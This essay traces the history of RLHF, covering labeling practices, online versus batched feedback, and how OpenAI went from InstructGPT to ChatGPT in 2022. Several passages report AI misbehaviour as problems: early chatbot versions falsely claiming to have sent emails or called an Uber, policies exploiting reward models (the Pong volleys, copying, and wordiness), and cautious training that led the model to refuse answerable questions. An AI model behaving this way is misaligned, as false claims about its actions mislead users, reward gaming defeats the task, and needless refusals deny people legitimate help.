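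Most labelers on both the summarization and InstructGPT projects were under 40 and well educated. That probably mattered little for judging whether a summary matched a post, but it could matter more for InstructGPT, whose labelers also judged offensive language, advice and political opinions. Usually only one contractor judged each set of answers, so the training data seldom showed where people from different backgrounds would disagree.

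The labelers were also not free to apply their own preferences. Ouyang and colleagues write that the model learned from choices labelers made while following OpenAI's instructions in a paid job, and that the researchers settled doubtful cases in the chat room. Customers influenced the model by supplying most of the prompts, but labelers usually couldn't see what a customer wanted an answer for. The people who would later read the answers had no direct influence. OpenAI's researchers said they had matched the model to one particular group and did not claim it was the right group.

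High agreement with the researchers showed that labelers had understood the summarization task, but on questions where reasonable people differ, it may only show that the researchers hired people who thought as they did, or taught them to. Stiennon and colleagues had warned about this in 2020 and suggested that people from the affected groups should help define good behavior for such tasks.

### What took the time?

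Recruiting labelers was probably not the main obstacle. OpenAI found contractors in 2017, and Scale supplied labelers for the 2019, 2020 and 2022 projects. Results improved greatly between the 2019 and 2020 projects, even though Scale supplied labelers for both.

Writing the instructions took more effort, but the researchers could do it only once they knew what they wanted. The 2019 instructions never mentioned copying, and a longer document written at the same time would probably have left it out too. The researchers wrote the better instructions of 2020 after judging many summaries themselves and arguing about the results.

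Judging by what changed between projects, learning what to ask labelers for seems to have taken the longest. The researchers replaced ratings with a choice among four answers, then with a choice between two, and then with full rankings alongside specific questions about each answer. Most of these changes followed a problem they found by collecting labels and looking at them. None of the projects recorded how long each part took, though the 2020 researchers do say that keeping quality high took a significant amount of their own time.

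By 2022, OpenAI still had not settled what labelers should value most. It told them to put helpfulness first when they labeled InstructGPT's training data, but to put truthfulness and avoiding harm first in the final tests. Ouyang and colleagues say the test priorities were the ones they really cared about, but using them in training would have meant deciding when the model should refuse a request, which they left for later work.

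## Must feedback be collected while the model trains?

RLHF projects have gathered comparisons while the policy trains (online collection), between rounds of training (batch collection), or all at once from the starting model's outputs (one-off collection).

The papers use "online" and "offline" inconsistently. Ziegler and colleagues call one-off collection "offline", while Stiennon and colleagues use the same word for collection in batches. Bai and colleagues call their weekly batches "online" and acknowledge that this isn't the usual meaning.

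### Why old comparisons lose their value

The problem under all three schedules is that a reward model learns from the outputs that labelers compared, but training changes the policy's outputs.

Suppose that 1 in 10,000 of the starting model's answers includes an invented phone number, and that the reward model happens to score such answers highly. A comparison provides evidence about whether labelers like invented numbers only if exactly one of the two answers includes one. If a share p of all answers includes one, a share 2p(1 − p) of the pairs will meet this condition. About two of 10,000 comparisons of the starting model's answers would do so. Once training has led the policy to include invented numbers in half of its answers, about 500 of 1,000 new comparisons would. If labelers dislike invented phone numbers, the new labels will soon correct the reward model.

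Even fresh labels reveal little about a habit that nearly all answers share. If 98% of answers have the habit, only about 4% of pairs differ in it, and if all of them have it, labelers can't vote against it. The copying models of 2019 came close to this on news articles. Including answers from other models or from people in the comparisons therefore helps.

*RLHF Deciphered*, a 2024 survey of the method, explains that the starting model's outputs mostly earn low rewards, so a reward model trained on them is poorly calibrated for the higher-scoring outputs the model produces later.

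### More labels early, fewer later

In 2017, contractors could judge clips quickly enough to keep up with training. Christiano and colleagues asked them for labels at a falling rate. For Atari, the rate after T frames was roughly proportional to

5,000,000 / (T + 5,000,000)

The labeling rate fell to half its initial level after 5 million frames and to a tenth after 45 million. For the robots, it halved after 2 million. The early labels gave the policy a usable reward, and the later ones let the reward predictor adapt as the policy reached new situations. Human contractors followed this schedule only approximately.

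For Atari, the researchers also trained the reward predictor for 200 passes over the first labels before the policy began to learn. Otherwise, an untrained predictor might have led the policy to learn bad behavior that it could not unlearn. They trained the predictor on only the latest 3,000 labels so that new labels would still have enough influence when the total grew large.

To find out whether the later labels mattered, the researchers ran a version that received all its labels at the start. The resulting policies did poorly, and labelers' mistakes can't explain why, because the labels were synthetic. In Pong, some policies learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of moves. The reward predictor had captured only part of the true reward. Presumably its clips of random play showed the program losing many points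 and winning very few.

Christiano and colleagues concluded that human feedback generally has to be collected during training. But a policy that starts with random weights is close to the worst case for collecting all the feedback at the start, because its early play includes almost nothing of what it will later do. A pretrained language model already writes some answers of the kind labelers want, so it was possible that collecting feedback only once would work better for text.

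### A training run that waited for labelers

Ziegler and colleagues built an online system for text in 2019 and compared it with one-off collection. Their system set a target for the number of labels it should have before the policy wrote its nth answer:

l(n) = N₀ + (N − N₀)(1 − (1 − n/Nπ)²)

N₀ is the number of labels at the start, N is the final number, and Nπ is the number of answers the policy writes during training, which was 2 million. With invented values of N₀ = 20,000 and N = 60,000, the system needs 20,000 labels before training begins. Halfway through, n/Nπ is 0.5 and the bracket equals 0.75, so three quarters of the 40,000 new labels are due, bringing the total to 50,000. The required rate starts at one label for every 25 answers, drops to one for every 50 at the halfway point, and reaches zero at the end. If N₀ equals N, all the labels are collected before training begins.

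If labels were late, training paused until they arrived. To make pauses less likely, the system always kept at least 1,000 questions waiting for labelers. The 2017 policies had kept playing whether or not anyone was labeling.

The system trained the reward model before the policy gave its first answer, then retrained it 19 times, each time after the same number of new labels. In the invented case, this happened roughly every 2,000 labels, with about half of the retrainings in the first 30% of the run. Each time, the reward model started again from the original language model and made one pass through all the labels collected so far.

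Most questions showed labelers four answers by the current policy. Some instead showed two by the policy and two by the starting model, which let the researchers track whether the policy was improving. They could also add these answers to the reward model's training data.

The table shows how often labelers preferred the model trained with online collection to one trained on the same number of one-off labels.

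| Task | Labels for each model | Online model preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Cheerful continuations | 5,000 | 50% |
| Descriptive continuations | 5,000 | 52% |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 60,000 | 64% |
| Summaries of news articles | 60,000 | 65% |

The paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit posts, but its results give 64%. Either way, online collection worked better for summaries and made almost no difference on the style tasks. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that the style tasks may not have needed online collection because they required so little data.

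The result for summaries is less certain than it looks. Each model came from a single training run. On news, the online model's average ROUGE score was 3 points higher, but the researchers warn that this gap could be mostly noise. The labelers who judged the final summaries came from the same pool that had rewarded copying during training, so the online model may have won partly by fitting their habits better. In the online model's favor, the researchers found that the one-off model's summaries of Reddit posts were often inaccurate.

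The test also left out the main practical advantage of one-off collection, which is time to check the labels. The researchers had expected online collection to be crucial, so they collected the one-off labels through the same system, which was built for fast answers. The experiment therefore compared fresh labels with old ones of similar quality, rather than with carefully checked ones.

### What online collection cost

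Ziegler and colleagues named three disadvantages of their online system. One was that the software slowed development, because data collection, reward model training and policy training all ran together, and a bug in any of them broke the whole run.

The researchers also found it hard to improve one part of the system at a time. If a policy got worse, the cause might be the labels, the reward model or PPO, all of which were changing. They could often find the fault only by switching briefly to one-off collection, for example by training a reward model on its own, and then switched back until the next problem.

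The third was quality control. By the time Scale AI, the labeling company, identified a careless worker, some of that person's answers might already have trained the reward model and, through it, the policy. The researchers often noticed a drop in label quality only when a run had ended or even long afterward.

Ziegler and colleagues proposed collecting feedback in batches as a compromise, with the reward model frozen while the policy trained. Labelers could take much longer over each batch. Researchers could work on the reward model without running anything else, and could use existing methods from supervised learning to choose the most informative comparisons for a batch. The paper cites a 2016 study of simple dialogue by Li and others, which found in simulation that batched and online training performed similarly.

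### Larger batches, then weekly ones

Stiennon and colleagues collected feedback in batches for their 2020 summarizer. They had no systematic plan for which models' summaries to send to labelers and chose whatever seemed best at the time. Summaries by policies trained with PPO entered the data late. According to the paper's appendix, they appeared in none of the comparisons used to train the first two generations of reward models, about 6% of those for the third, and 23% of those for the last.

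The last set of labels concentrated on the kind of summaries that the reward model scored least reliably. Nearly half of its comparisons used summaries from two PPO policies that were about as far from the supervised model as the final policies would be.

More than three quarters of the comparisons still contained no PPO summary, and the project succeeded. InstructGPT's labelers also mostly ranked answers from supervised models. Neither project tested its schedule against the alternatives, but both show that a reward model doesn't need retraining every time the policy changes, at least when a KL penalty keeps the policy near its starting point.

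Anthropic's 2022 assistant project used much shorter cycles. For about five weeks, Bai and colleagues retrained their reward models and policies roughly once a week and had crowdworkers talk to the new policies. Each time, they trained new models on all the data instead of continuing to train the old ones. This phase produced 22,000 comparisons of helpfulness. They had already collected 44,000 with their initial model and 52,000 with best-of-N selection, usually with N = 16.

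The researchers expected the new policies to supply more high-scoring replies, which were rare in the earlier data and which the reward models scored less reliably. But RLHF also makes a policy's replies less varied, so crowdworkers have fewer differences to compare. The researchers therefore gave them several policies at once, from different weeks and different points in training.

Better replies were harder to rank, and the final reward model's accuracy at predicting crowdworkers' choices fell from 74% on comparisons from the initial model to 70% on those from best-of-N selection and 67% on those from the weekly policies. Even after the weekly updates, crowdworkers' ratings of the policies did not match the reward models' predictions.

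Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policies from the weekly process to earlier ones, but those policies also had about 20% more training data and better settings. To separate these effects, Bai and colleagues trained two 52-billion-parameter policies with identical settings and about 44,000 comparisons each. One policy's comparisons came only from the initial model. The other's came in equal parts from the initial model, best-of-N selection and the weekly policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture.

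This is better evidence for fresh comparisons than the 2019 test, because the researchers controlled for the amount of data. It doesn't show that weekly updates were necessary, since best-of-N selection supplied as much of the mixture as the weekly policies did. The crowdworkers also changed over the project, and Bai and colleagues think the workers' quality probably improved, so some of the gain may have come from better labels instead of better replies.

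### How long does a batch take?

Stiennon and colleagues don't report how long each cycle lasted, but the labeling time can be roughly estimated. About 17,700 comparisons separated the last two generations of reward models. If each comparison took five minutes, they would have taken about 1,475 hours. At the same rate, the whole dataset would have taken about 5,400 hours, which fits the "thousands" of hours that the researchers mention.

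| Step | Assumptions | Days | What would shorten it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect 17,700 comparisons | 36 labelers, 20 hours a week each | 14 | More labelers |
| Check the labels | A guess | 3 | More reviewers, or checking as labels arrive |
| Train the reward model | A guess | 1 | More computing |
| Train the policy with PPO | 320 GPU-days spread over 64 GPUs | 5 | More computing, up to a point |
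| Total | | 23 | |

Doubling the number of labelers would cut the cycle from 23 days to 16, if the new people were already trained. Even with unlimited labelers, the cycle would take 9 days, because labelers can't compare a new policy's answers until that policy exists, and the policy can't train against a reward model that doesn't have its labels yet. More computing power would shorten these steps, but they would still have to happen in the same order.

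Smaller batches shorten the cycle too. At the same rate, the 2020 team could have collected 4,400 comparisons, Anthropic's weekly number, in about three and a half days. Offering several policies at once would also let people keep labeling while the next one trained, though some comparisons would be slightly out of date.

On these assumptions, four cycles with 65,000 comparisons in total would take about three months. If each comparison took ten minutes, the four cycles would take less than five months. The 2020 paper appeared a year after the 2019 one, so waiting for batches probably accounts for less than half of that gap. Mistakes in the instructions could cause longer delays, because researchers might discover them only after training on a whole batch.

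### Fresh answers without fresh labels

Researchers have since made repeated collection a standard part of RLHF. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, a 2023 theoretical paper on the practice, cites Anthropic's weekly schedule and Meta's Llama 2 as cases where human evaluations improved significantly. Llama 2's developers started with 1.5 million publicly available comparisons, then added new ones while keeping the originals in the training data throughout. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), production pipelines rarely consist of a single pass, and developers repeatedly update the comparisons, reward models, test prompts and safety policies.

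Most of these systems collect feedback in batches. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) uses large batches instead of updating the policy after every comparison, because updating a language model takes a lot of computation. *RLHF Workflow* (2024) gives a detailed recipe for collecting feedback repeatedly, because Anthropic and Meta had not released enough of their data and training details for others to reproduce their work.

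In another debate, "online" and "offline" refer to whether a policy learns from answers it writes during training. Many newer methods are offline in this sense, training the policy directly on a fixed set of comparisons. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024), a study from Google DeepMind, compared the two kinds of method and found a clear advantage for the online ones. Neither the quality of the offline data nor the range of answers it covered could convincingly explain the difference. Policies trained offline were better than those trained online at telling which of two answers was better, but worse at writing answers.

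By this definition, even the 2019 system that collected human feedback only once was online, because its policy kept writing new answers for the reward model to score. The 2024 result therefore supports training a policy on its own answers, as OpenAI had done with PPO in every text project since 2019, but it doesn't show that people must keep judging those answers during training.

### Getting more from each label

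More recent work returns to continuous collection, mainly because it can require fewer labels. A fixed set of comparisons can include many whose outcomes the reward model could already predict. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) studies which comparisons would reduce uncertainty about the reward fastest. It proposes a new rule for choosing them and proves a limit on how much reward the policy loses while learning.

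The 2017 system tried to choose informative comparisons based on disagreement among three reward predictors, with mixed results. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) report much larger gains with Google's Gemma language models. Their algorithm updates the reward model and the policy as labels arrive. The reward model also estimates how uncertain its scores are, and the algorithm uses these estimates to choose comparisons that should be more informative. Adding a small positive amount to each training signal for the policy also helps.

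With fewer than 20,000 labels, this algorithm matched offline RLHF trained on 200,000. Asghari and colleagues extrapolate that the advantage would grow to a thousandfold at 1 million labels. The algorithm combines several changes, so continuous updating may account for only part of the tenfold reduction in labels.

If savings of this size hold up with human labelers, they change the trade-off that Ziegler and colleagues faced. With the same number of labels, their online system produced summaries that their labelers judged somewhat better, but the labels were much harder to check. A project that needs only a tenth as many labels could have several people answer each question, although it would still have to catch careless answers before the policy learned from them.

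## What filled the ten months between InstructGPT and ChatGPT?

OpenAI made InstructGPT the default model on its API on 27 January 2022 and released ChatGPT on 30 November. The training method changed little between the two releases. The table lists the main events of the year at OpenAI and elsewhere.

| 2022 | OpenAI | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| January | InstructGPT becomes the API default; GPT-3.5 finishes training at about this time | Google publishes a paper on its chatbot LaMDA |
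| March | text-davinci-002 joins the API; the InstructGPT paper appears | |
| April | | Anthropic publishes a paper on its assistant |
| May | Shows a chatbot at Microsoft's Build conference | |
| August | GPT-4 finishes training | Meta puts its chatbot BlenderBot 3 online; Stability AI releases the image generator Stable Diffusion |
| September | | DeepMind announces Sparrow |
| November | text-davinci-003 joins the API; ChatGPT follows on the 30th | Meta withdraws its science chatbot Galactica |

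John Schulman, who led the work on ChatGPT, gave one of the fullest accounts of that year in his May 2024 interview with Patel. He was recalling his own project a year and a half after its release.

### GPT-3.5 and its many names

OpenAI had ChatGPT's base model, GPT-3.5, almost from the start of the ten months. It finished training in early 2022, according to both Schulman and OpenAI's launch post.

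OpenAI trained the GPT-3.5 family of models on text and code from before the last quarter of 2021. The base model, code-davinci-002, was good at completing code. OpenAI built text-davinci-002 on it to follow instructions, then improved that model to make text-davinci-003. Microsoft Learn's *Is text-davinci-003 GPT 3.0 and different from ChatGPT, GPT-3.5?* reproduces part of the OpenAI index that listed these models.

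OpenAI did not use the name GPT-3.5 publicly until it published the index, so customers could not easily tell that text-davinci-002 was more than an update to GPT-3. FindAIList, a software directory that dates the model to March 2022, still lists it under GPT-3. The name InstructGPT is also confusing. Liam Fedus, who worked on ChatGPT, said in 2023 that ChatGPT came from the same language model as InstructGPT. That is true of text-davinci-002, which OpenAI also called an InstructGPT model, but the models in the InstructGPT paper were based on GPT-3.

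OpenAI's index also listed how it had trained each model:

| Model | Base model | Further training |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-001 | GPT-3 | Supervised fine-tuning, including on top-rated model answers |
| text-davinci-002 | GPT-3.5 | Supervised fine-tuning, including on top-rated model answers |
| text-davinci-003 | GPT-3.5 | PPO against a reward model |
| ChatGPT | GPT-3.5 | PPO against a reward model, with conversations added to the data |

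OpenAI called the supervised method FeedME. Labelers rated the models' answers, and OpenAI fine-tuned on those that scored 7 out of 7, together with examples written by people. This method uses human feedback but no reward model or reinforcement learning. It also discards much of the labelers' feedback. If they give one answer in five the top mark, 50,000 ratings produce 10,000 training examples, and the model learns nothing from the other 40,000 answers, whereas a reward model could learn from those too.

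The index is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's January 2022 announcement that RLHF was behind the new default models. The InstructGPT paper describes models trained with PPO, but the index lists text-davinci-001, the GPT-3 model that followed the early test version on the API, under FeedME. If the index is right, most customers did not get a model trained with reinforcement learning until text-davinci-003, shortly before ChatGPT. In that case, PPO moved from a research paper into OpenAI's products during 2022.

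It is less clear how much customers gained from the change. In its documentation, OpenAI later described text-davinci-002 as similar in capability to text-davinci-003 but trained with supervised learning instead of reinforcement learning. This was a one-line product description rather than a measurement. OpenAI withdrew all the text-davinci models in January 2024, so outside researchers can no longer compare the two.

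### From web search to conversation

Schulman had worked on WebGPT, which answered one question at a time. He told Patel that the next version obviously had to be conversational. People want to ask follow-up questions, and the model should sometimes ask for clarification when a question is ambiguous.

The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024) also traces ChatGPT to WebGPT, but says WebGPT had a conversational interface that the team reused. This doesn't fit the WebGPT paper, so Schulman's account is more likely right.

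The team spent most of 2022 working on the new assistant, which was built on GPT-3.5 and had the working name "Chat with GPT-3.5". At first it could browse the web, as WebGPT had. The team later emphasized browsing less because the model had already learned so much in pretraining that looking things up was no longer the most interesting part. They also noticed early on that the assistant was good at helping with code.

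According to The Verge, OpenAI showed a chatbot at Microsoft's Build conference for software developers in May, four months after InstructGPT, and almost nobody took notice. How closely the chatbot resembled ChatGPT is unclear.

The team also gave the assistant to friends and family. The Verge puts their number at about 50, while Schulman said 30 or 40 in an interview with Manke for the University of California, Berkeley. He recalled that they "basically liked it, but no one really raved about it". Fedus remembered about 10% of them using it every day, or only four or five people. Two testers, both company founders, kept it open for 12 to 16 hours a day, according to Christina Kim, another researcher on the project. The team later took this as an early sign that some people would keep coming back, but at the time the test gave them little reason to hurry.

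The OpenAI team considered turning the assistant into a narrower product for meetings, writing or coding, because its weaknesses were obvious. Fedus recalled that it could not even do arithmetic. Schulman argued for keeping it general.

### Why conversation made labeling easier

Schulman thought the instruction models' task confused both the models and the labelers, a problem he came to appreciate only by comparing it with chat. He described the task to Patel as "complete this text, but in a nice or helpful way".

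Suppose a customer types "Five tips for a job interview". Someone completing a document might add a subtitle, write the tips in a magazine style, or continue with more headlines. InstructGPT's labelers had to guess which of these the customer wanted. If someone sends the same words as a message in a conversation, they almost certainly want five tips.

Schulman said that people already had an intuitive idea of how a helpful robot should behave, so they found it easier to tell what a chat model was supposed to do. As a result, he said, the model had a more coherent personality and more reliably behaved sensibly. If he is right, switching to a chat format improved the labels without any change in the labelers or the algorithm. But this is his judgment from working on both chat and instruction models. OpenAI has not published how often labelers agreed with each other on each kind of model, which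 would test it.

In its launch post, OpenAI described the method as the "same methods as InstructGPT, but with slight differences in the data collection setup". The differences were all in how the company collected conversations:

1. Trainers, OpenAI's term for its labelers here, wrote example conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant. They could see replies suggested by a model while they wrote.
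2. OpenAI converted the InstructGPT data into conversations and mixed it with the new examples for supervised fine-tuning.
3. Trainers talked to the resulting chatbot. OpenAI picked one of the chatbot's messages at random, had the model write several alternatives, and asked trainers to rank them.
4. OpenAI trained a reward model on the rankings and the chatbot on the reward model with PPO, and went through the process several times.

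The mathematics stayed the same. The reward model still gave a score r(x, y) to a reply y, but x was now the whole conversation before that reply instead of a prompt. The reward model could therefore learn to score a reply lower for ignoring something the user had mentioned three messages earlier.

OpenAI mixed the two kinds of data fairly late, after a period of focusing mostly on the instruction models. Schulman said the aim was to combine the strengths of both. The chat models were easier to use and better at identifying what they could not do.

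One problem took very little data to fix. Early versions would claim to have sent an email or called an Uber, because that is what a helpful assistant would say. Schulman recalled that the team wrote roughly 30 examples in which the assistant explained that it could not do such things. The fix also worked for many abilities that the examples didn't mention. LIMA's small set of examples later had a similarly broad effect, though Schulman was describing an informal fix, not a controlled experiment.

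False statements about the world were harder to prevent, and OpenAI gave three reasons in the launch post. Reinforcement learning rewarded the model for answers trainers would prefer, with no source of truth to check them against. Training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions it could answer. And in supervised fine-tuning, trainers wrote example answers from their own knowledge, although the right example depended on what the model had already learned.

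This last problem can arise when a trainer writes, for example, that a small town dates from 1887. If the base model has learned that fact, the example teaches it to give the date, but otherwise it teaches the model to produce a plausible year whenever someone asks about a town. Conversely, a trainer who writes "I don't know" in response to a question the model could have answered teaches it to hold back.

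OpenAI also admitted that ChatGPT was often too wordy and kept repeating that it was a language model trained by OpenAI. The company blamed over-optimization and trainers' preference for longer answers that look more thorough, citing papers by Stiennon's and Gao's groups. The 2020 summarization project had encountered the same bias toward length.

### Could an outsider have built it?

OpenAI let customers fine-tune some of its models through the API, so Patel asked whether anyone could have made ChatGPT this way. Schulman said "not exactly". He couldn't remember which models were available, but he thought customers could have made something "decently close" if they had been able to fine-tune GPT-3.5.

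Without reinforcement learning, Schulman did not think a single round of fine-tuning on human-written answers would be enough, even if the answers were excellent, because a model can't fit such data perfectly. He would have had people edit the model's own answers, trained on the edited versions, and repeated the process. An edited answer stays close to something the model can already write, and the edits address the mistakes it actually makes. OpenAI's trainers had some of this benefit when they used a model's suggestions to help write example conversations.

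He also pointed out that text-davinci-003 with a chat interface would have come fairly close to ChatGPT. The model was good at writing and poetry but less accurate than ChatGPT and worse at recognizing its own limits. An outside developer could have written such an interface between the two releases, but would have had very little time.

He went further in a later remark quoted in TeamDay's *John Schulman*, saying that "with full hindsight" a few people could probably have reached the level of GPT-3.5 in 2018 or 2019. The claim is impossible to test, but it suggests he thought that even the base model was delayed partly because people had not yet learned what to build.

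### GPT-4 takes over

Schulman said that GPT-4 finished training in August 2022. He told Manke only that it was done before ChatGPT came out. OpenAI's main reinforcement learning effort at the time was on instruction following, because the models it was selling were instruction-following models. The first fine-tuned versions of GPT-4 used the same data and tools.

GPT-4 sometimes gave amazing answers, but it also made things up and at times produced what Schulman called "pretty unhinged outputs", so it clearly wasn't ready to release. It was still much stronger than GPT-3.5, and Schulman said people "forgot about chat for a little while".

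Business Insider, citing Forbes, gives a somewhat different reason for the pause. It reports that OpenAI set the chatbot aside and worked on alternatives around the time Stable Diffusion became popular, following its release in August. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said that nobody on the staff had been "that enamored" with the chatbot or thought it really useful.

In both accounts, OpenAI lost interest in chat in late summer. The accounts differ on whether the distraction came mainly from inside the company or from the success of a rival's image generator. Both could be true, though Schulman was closer to the work. A company with a much better model had an obvious reason to look for a better product to build around it. Neither account gives a date for when chat became a priority again.

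### Four other assistants

Google also had a chatbot in 2022 and had been working on conversation for longer than OpenAI, first with Meena and then with LaMDA. Schulman thought Google's systems were good at chat but aimed mostly at entertainment, such as playing a character, rather than at tasks like reorganizing a user's code. WRAL TechWire describes LaMDA as an experimental internal system that the general public "never really got to see".

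Anthropic's assistant was closer to ChatGPT in method and purpose, but the company did not offer a chatbot to the public that year. Helen Toner, then a member of OpenAI's board, later co-wrote a paper arguing that Anthropic deliberately held back its chatbot Claude until another company had released something similarly capable, and so avoided adding to the hype around AI.

DeepMind did not release Sparrow either, although the chatbot could already back up its answers with evidence from the web.

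Meta released a chatbot, BlenderBot 3, to the public in the United States in August as a free online demonstration, almost four months before ChatGPT. In November, Meta also released Galactica, a model for scientific writing, but took it down within days after it produced false research. According to Business Insider, OpenAI's Fedus mentioned this episode when he explained why the team had low expectations for ChatGPT.

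At least two other laboratories had already used reinforcement learning from human judgments to train a general assistant, and at least one company had offered a free chatbot to the public. OpenAI was the first to do both with a model as capable as GPT-3.5. There is no common test of the 2022 systems, so we can't tell whether Anthropic or DeepMind could have had a similar success by releasing theirs a few months earlier.

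### Who decided to release it?

According to The Verge, whose account comes from people who worked on the launch, some of the team wanted to wait for GPT-4 or something more polished, especially after seeing other companies' chatbots fail. Fedus and Kim said that Schulman had the deciding vote. He and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wanted an early release and thought it important to get AI into people's hands quickly. Schulman made the final decision about two weeks before the end of November.

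An article from the third anniversary of ChatGPT's release, excerpted in Briefly's *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT*, reports that some employees were nervous about rushing out an unfinished product. Altman "forged ahead" because he hoped to beat a competitor to market and see how ordinary people would use the technology. The Verge also mentions earlier New York Times reporting that some of the team feared competitors would reach the market first.

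The accounts of who wanted the release are compatible, since a chief executive can push for an early launch while the head of the project chooses the day. They differ more on motive. Fedus and Kim, talking two years later about a success they had helped create, emphasized the wish to let people try the technology. The anniversary article emphasizes competition. In the launch post, OpenAI gave a third reason: to get feedback and learn about the model's strengths and weaknesses. It also ran a contest with prizes of up to $500 in API credits for useful reports. All three motives probably played a part, and the public record doesn't show which one determined the date.

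OpenAI seems to have consulted few of its employees about the launch. Willison (2023) quotes reporting by Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel that many who weren't directly involved, including some who worked on safety, didn't realize it had happened.

The board of directors may not have known either. Shivon Zilis, a former board member, testified in 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's change from a nonprofit to a commercial company. She said the board "voiced extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, so she was hardly a neutral witness. Her testimony also leaves unclear whether the board objected before the release or only afterwards.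 The jury rejected Musk's suit later in May, as Tabios (2026) reported in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, but the case did not depend on what the board knew about ChatGPT.

After Schulman decided, the team canceled their Thanksgiving plans. Most of the system existed by then, according to Kim, but nobody had tested its security, so they spent much of the two weeks trying to make it misbehave.

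### Where the time went

These accounts allow a rough division of the 307 days. The activities overlapped, so their lengths can't simply be added together.

| Activity | When | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Training the base model | Finished in early 2022 | The exact date |
| Collecting conversations and training the chatbot | Most of the year | How many people, conversations and rounds it took |
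| Testing with friends and family | Some months or weeks before November | When it began, and on which version |
| Working on GPT-4 and other products instead | From about August | How long chat was neglected |
| Deciding on and preparing the release | Mid-November, about two weeks | How long the debate had lasted before that |

At the estimated pace of the 2020 summarization project, four rounds of collecting comparisons and retraining would take about three of the ten months. ChatGPT's conversations may have been slower to label than Reddit summaries, and OpenAI also had to collect the example conversations and convert the older data, but it could hire more people. Even if the rounds took twice as long as in 2020, they would take only six months.

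OpenAI spent the rest of the time on experiments, testing, and work unrelated to chat. How much of that time was avoidable depends on when the team first had a model good enough to release. If the July version was nearly as good as the November release, OpenAI lost four months mainly because GPT-4 was more exciting. If the improvement came from mixing the chat and instruction data, which happened after people had turned to GPT-4, the earlier version might have disappointed users and the delay was useful. OpenAI has published no comparison of its 2022 chat models, so it is unclear which explanation is right.

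OpenAI launched ChatGPT two weeks after making the final decision to release it. Nobody has described a technical advance in November that made the launch possible.

### A million users in five days

OpenAI's staff expected a small audience. In an internal poll that The Verge describes, most people guessed that ChatGPT would attract between 10,000 and 50,000 users, and when someone suggested a million, others called it wildly optimistic. Hao and Warzel described a betting pool on the number of users in the first week, with a highest guess of 100,000. These may have been separate polls, but on either account nearly everyone guessed far too low. Brockman later wrote that the team had expected the real excitement to come with GPT-4.

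Users in Japan overloaded the servers within hours of ChatGPT's launch. The chatbot reached a million users in five days, and Mollman (2022), in *ChatGPT gained 1 million users in under a week*, already discussed whether it would disrupt web search. The Verge reports more than 30 million users after two months, while MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here’s where it came from* (2023) mentions outside estimates of 100 million in January. The two figures may be based on different ways of counting users.

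ChatGPT's popularity puzzled the team, because most of the technology had been available for months. Schulman offered Manke several explanations. ChatGPT was easier to use than earlier models of similar quality. It perhaps made things up seldom enough to be "slightly above threshold". And people who saw a friend's clever use of it could try the same thing.

Two other releases from that summer and autumn help to weigh these explanations. OpenAI built text-davinci-003 from the same family of base models and with the same reinforcement learning method as ChatGPT, but offered it through an API aimed at developers, and it caused much less excitement. BlenderBot 3 was a free chatbot that had been online since August without becoming a sensation. Neither a capable model nor a free chatbot was enough alone. ChatGPT combined the two, and anyone with a web browser could try it and share the link.

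## Was the method held back by models, labeling or ideas?

ChatGPT mostly combined components that already existed. The table gives an early example of each main component and the year OpenAI first used that component in training language models on human feedback.

| Component | Early example | OpenAI's language work |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison formula | 1952, Bradley and Terry | 2019 |
| Conversation with a program in plain language | 1966, Weizenbaum's ELIZA | 2022 |
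| Repeating old training data to prevent forgetting | 1990s, under the name "rehearsal" | 2022 |
| Reward learned from a person's signals | 2008, Knox and Stone | 2019 |
| Reinforcement learning from preferences | 2011 to 2012, Akrour's and Wilson's groups | 2019 |
| KL penalty for staying near a pretrained model | 2016, Jaques and colleagues (conference paper in 2017) | 2019 |
| Comparisons used to train deep networks | June 2017, Christiano and colleagues | 2019 |
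| PPO | July 2017, OpenAI | 2019 |
| Human examples before human comparisons | 2018, Ibarz and colleagues | 2019 in a side experiment, 2020 as standard |
| Reward model built on a pretrained language model | 2019, Böhm's and Ziegler's groups | 2019 |
| Training on whatever customers typed | 2021, OpenAI | 2021 |

Eight of these eleven components existed by the summer of 2017. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) traces the method's roots to the advice, in a French logic textbook of 1662, to weigh good and bad outcomes by their probability. It attributes the step from summarizers to WebGPT and InstructGPT "primarily" to larger starting models and larger sets of human data. The paper is a literature review and makes this claim in passing, without an experiment to support it, but the claim fits the dates.

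### New ideas or repairs?

More than two years passed between PPO, the last mathematical idea in the table, and OpenAI's first use of it on text with human feedback. If missing ideas had caused the delay, results should have improved soon after each new idea appeared.

The later additions look more like fixes. OpenAI made supervised fine-tuning the standard first step after models trained without it had learned to copy. It mixed pretraining text into PPO after PPO had lowered scores on standard tests. Mixing in earlier training data was a decades-old remedy, but nobody could have seen the scores fall before training a general model this way.

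Training on whatever people typed is the best candidate for a new idea, but the ambition to build a general assistant from human feedback was in print two years before GPT-3. Researchers had wanted one model for many language tasks for some time. In June 2018, McCann and colleagues at the software company Salesforce turned ten tasks, including translation and summarization, into questions for a single model to answer. Also in 2018, Leike and colleagues at DeepMind published a research agenda for learned rewards, which Lambert and colleagues treat as the origin of RLHF for language models. Leike's group claimed that the approach would suit any user's preferences "provided we can supply enough feedback".

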